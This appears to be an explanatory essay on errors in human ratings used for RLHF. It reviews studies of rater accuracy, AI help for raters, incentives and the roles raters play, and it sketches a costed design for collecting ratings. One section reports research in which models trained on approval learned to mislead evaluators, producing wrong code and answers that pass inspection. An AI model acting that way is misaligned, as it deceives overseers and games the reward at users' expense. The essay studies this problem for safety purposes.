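Fact-checking data from Google DeepMind suggest that real errors also cluster on certain items. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people judged the accuracy of a total of 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time. Majority verdicts, from an average of 5.5 people per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If everyone had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, majority verdicts from five people would have been right about 90% of the time.

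Voting helped even less in a reading test reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Four people had five minutes per question to answer 100 multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Individuals got 48.6% right, and a vote weighted by confidence got 50.0%. On exam questions from many subjects, voting raised accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0%, perhaps because different people knew different things, whereas everyone in the reading test was short of time.

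### Approval without correctness

Training can make shared errors more common, because a model rewarded for looking right may get better at looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgments of such arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

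Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
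| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the reward, rather than the training method, caused the problem.

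Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three cases, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test that evaluators wrote, and were harder to read. In the reading task, evaluators approved well over half of the trained model's wrong answers. At that rate, larger panels would often do worse than single raters.

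Wen and colleagues set time limits only for this final evaluation. The people whose judgments of arguments trained the first reward model had no time limit, so giving raters more time might not have prevented the problem. Every question had a right answer and the study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show what evaluators would have preferred after learning of the errors.

### What experts notice

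In medicine, people who can't check an answer may judge it by its writing. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected patients' questions from an online health service and had GPT-3, a much older model than today's, answer them. Four physicians graded the AI's answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of answers by doctors. The participants also found the low-accuracy answers easier to understand than the doctors'.

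The experts' grades may have been biased too. Physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', but six physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Some answers that the public supposedly misjudged may therefore have been more accurate than their "low accuracy" label implies. The study also measured trust and willingness to follow the advice, but not whether people would still want an answer once they knew what was wrong with it.

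A study of emotional support came closer to separating what raters notice from what they want. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It wrote one reply by default, one as a friend and one as a therapist. The friend's replies were more likely than the therapist's to endorse the poster's account, for example by agreeing that someone else had behaved badly, and less likely to offer another way of seeing the situation.

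Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public judged some of these replies. Both clinical raters found a form of endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of those (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could be from 42% to 75%. Lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

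Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings have a blind spot. But a lay rater may also notice that a reply endorses the writer's side and think that a friend should do so. The researchers accept that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. Because the form asked about endorsement and helpfulness separately, a developer could compare the helpfulness scores of raters who noticed the endorsement with those of raters who didn't. Pointing out the endorsement to a random half of the raters would be a better test. It is also unclear how often the lay raters were mistaken, since the clinical raters agreed with each other much less about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40) than about soothing (0.80).

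*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a sharper gap. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

Careful non-experts sometimes do as well as experts, though. In the political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues studied, the doctoral students disagreed with the original experts' labels no more than with one another. A developer should therefore measure the gap between non-experts and experts on each kind of task before paying for specialists.

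### Giving raters an AI assistant

An AI system might find flaws that raters can't find themselves. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people who could question a chatbot got 76.8% of the reading questions right, compared with 48.6% without it and at most 66.9% for the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, the figures were 75.4%, 57.2% and 65.6%. These results were encouraging, but participants saw the correct answer after each question, and the researchers left out the best unaided participant in each task.

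The participants may not have learned to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants were less likely to get exam questions right after longer conversations. They suggest, as a simpler explanation for the gains, that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. This strategy stops helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the rater can.

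Their own experiments used questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, chosen so that the AI's answer was right 75% of the time. In the first experiment, 192 people were right 55% of the time before talking to a chatbot and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading arguments for both sides first didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, although it seemed to help on questions the chatbot got wrong. In the second, 106 freelancers spent up to about 20 minutes researching each of 48 AI answers. Half of them also received an AI-written list of things to check. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

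Jain and colleagues raised overall fact-checking accuracy from 87.7% with AI alone to 89.3% by using human verdicts for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. On those sentences, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones where it was wrong. Showing opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate", a short form of debate, made no significant difference either way. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy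 when it used a majority vote among people who saw only the evidence.

In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy.

Developers could also use AI models in place of expert raters. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested six models on 1,000 items that specialists in finance, law and biomedicine had labelled. On one legal task, none of the models without extended reasoning scored above 47.5%. Newer models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but the results from having three models discuss their answers are still relevant. The models ended in almost complete agreement, yet they often failed to settle on a correct answer that one of them had given at the start.

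All these experiments on assistance measured only accuracy, so an assistant could do well in them and still push raters towards its own preferences. If an AI critique tells raters that F has the wrong year and a childish tone, the remark about the year gives them a fact, but the remark about tone may sway them on a matter of taste. A developer could check for this by testing whether the assistant shifts votes on pairs of accurate answers that differ only in tone. Jain and colleagues note that people are by definition better than AI at judging human preferences, so a method of combining verdicts that works for facts may not work for taste.

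### Two opposite mistakes

In the two-program example, suppose that 20% of raters would choose F even if they knew about the bug, because the rare inputs never come up in their work and tidy code is easier to maintain. Of 100 raters, 60 miss the bug and choose F. Of the 40 who see it, 8 choose F anyway. F gets 68 votes, although only 20 of the 100 would choose it if informed.

| How the developer treats the votes | Share for F | Score gap |
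|---|---|---|
| Every vote shows what the rater wants | 68% | F ahead by 0.75 |
| Everyone votes again after learning of the bug | 20% | C ahead by 1.39 |
| Every vote for F is an error | 0% | C ahead without limit |

In the first row, the developer mistakes a misunderstanding for a value. A reward model trained on many such pairs gives high scores to tidy explanations and little weight to hidden bugs. A language model trained to raise those scores may then write more persuasive explanations of programs that don't work. Personalization wouldn't help if raters overlook the same bugs every time.

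In the last row, the developer removes a minority's values as error. Every remaining vote is then for C, so under the Bradley–Terry model a larger score gap always fits the votes slightly better, and only the limits of training stop the gap from growing. The reward model learns that no improvement in clarity could make up for even the rarest bug, and the cleaned data no longer shows that 20 people would disagree.

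Removing the raters themselves does further damage, because the developer also loses their votes on questions they understood. Even filtering for consistency can reverse verdicts, as it did in simulations by Ghafouri and colleagues.

### Paying for quality

Higher pay may lead raters to check more carefully, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and error rates still rose after training. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect, but the bonus depended on whether an AI system became more accurate by imitating their questions, and nobody earned it. Some participants in the second experiment could earn $15 per correct answer, but their instructions also differed from those given to earlier participants, so comparing the groups doesn't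 isolate the effect of the money.

A developer has to measure the quality of raters' judgments before rewarding it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. They compare two ways of monitoring raters, by checking their votes against an expert's or against their own repeated votes.

Agreement with an expert can be a poor measure of how careful a rater is. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of people firmly prefer one answer and 40% the other, and that careful raters and experts are drawn at random from this population for each pair. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take roughly 6,800 checks against an expert. Repeated votes separate them much faster.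 If both judge five pairs a second time, the careful rater matches all five earlier votes, while the coin-tosser has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so.

A rater who misses the same bug every time still passes a consistency test. Paying for agreement with an expert would give that rater a reason to learn about bugs. On matters of taste, the same payment would encourage raters to guess what the expert likes, and minority views would disappear from the data even if nobody filtered them out. So it makes sense to pay for correct answers on factual questions and for consistency on preference questions, with no penalty for abstaining.

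The researchers also compare two kinds of contract. One pays a fixed bonus if the rater's measured quality passes a threshold, and the other raises pay in proportion to measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe quality perfectly. When the company monitors four times as many votes, this loss falls to about a quarter of its original size with proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half with the fixed bonus. The monitoring measures raters' care, not their expertise, so more of it helps only with care.

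### What the developer wants from raters

The developer's reason for asking for a rater's vote also affects whether to correct, count or obey it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases that the developer has no time to decide. Under "evidence", they help the developer find out facts or what a community thinks. Under "authority", they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

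Applied to the two programs, these roles suggest different responses:

| Raters' role | A rater who missed the bug | A rater who saw it and chose F |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Correct the vote if the developer would choose C | Correct it for the same reason |
| Evidence about facts | Correct any claim that F works | Ask separately whether F works |
| Evidence about preferences | Explain the bug and ask again | Count the vote |
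| Authority | Explain the bug before the vote | Count the vote and respect the result |

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is an example of extension. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured rater applicants who agreed with them. In work published the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence.

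Agreement with the developer's answers is a sensible test for raters who apply the developer's policy, but it defeats the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public, because it removes people for holding the views they were there to represent. Coyne uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean failing to consider a minority's preferences when there is an ethical reason to consider them, and traces some cases to methods that treat those preferences as noise. A developer might also present raters as independent but overrule them in practice, and so appear to share responsibility that it has kept.

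Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into separate questions and choosing a role for each. Experts could check whether a program works, the developer could set the tone of the explanation, and a representative panel could decide how the system should handle political controversies. Someone still has to decide how much a rare bug matters compared with tidy code. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests asking which role fits that decision too. If the developer wants to know what users prefer, it has to present the tradeoff to people who know about the bug, because separate scores for correctness and tidiness wouldn't show how users weigh one against the other.

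Raters can be informed and still have authority over the result. A court gives jurors evidence before they decide, but it doesn't discard the votes of those who reach an unwelcome verdict. A developer could similarly explain the bug to everyone on a panel and then accept the panel's decision.

### A collection design and its cost

Few developers could afford to investigate every vote, but they could investigate a sample. Suppose a company wants 10,000 votes on hard comparisons. Each takes a rater 15 minutes and costs $5, while an expert needs half an hour and charges $50. With these invented prices, a design might look like this:

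| Part of the design | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes, with an option to abstain | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| Expert checks on 100 pairs, two experts per pair | 200 | $10,000 |
| Extra votes on those pairs, half with the experts' notes | 2,000 | $10,000 |
| Repeat votes without notes, several days later | 500 | $2,500 |

The additions cost $22,500, or 45% of the original budget. The company may also have to pay for more votes to replace abstentions.

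The company should choose the 100 pairs at random within each type of task, not just from those that divided raters. If 95% of raters miss a bug, nearly all of them will vote for the same program, so checking only the pairs they disagreed on would miss the error.

The two experts check each pair separately, without knowing which model wrote which answer, because physicians have given lower ratings to answers they knew came from AI. If the experts disagree, the company shouldn't count a rater's agreement with either one as an error. If they agree, they write a short note of checkable facts about both answers, with sources but no verdict, which is the kind of help that worked best for Jain and colleagues. Ten randomly chosen raters see each pair with the note and ten see it without. For a few pairs with no important flaw, the note contains only minor facts, so a shift in those votes would suggest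 that the notes persuade people.

With 1,000 votes in each group, the company can estimate the average effect of the notes on these 100 pairs to within about four percentage points. For a single pair, with ten votes in each group, the margin is more than 40 points. The company can therefore use the sample to find which types of task need expert help, but not to correct individual votes. If the notes change many votes on code and few on style, it could pay for expert checks on code and keep ordinary raters for style. It would need a new sample periodically, since raters improve with practice and models learn to produce different flaws.

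The informed votes are also useful for testing reward models. In the two-program example, a model that predicts 68% for F would look excellent when tested against ordinary votes, and one that predicts 20% would look poor. Testing against the votes of raters who had read the note would reverse that result.
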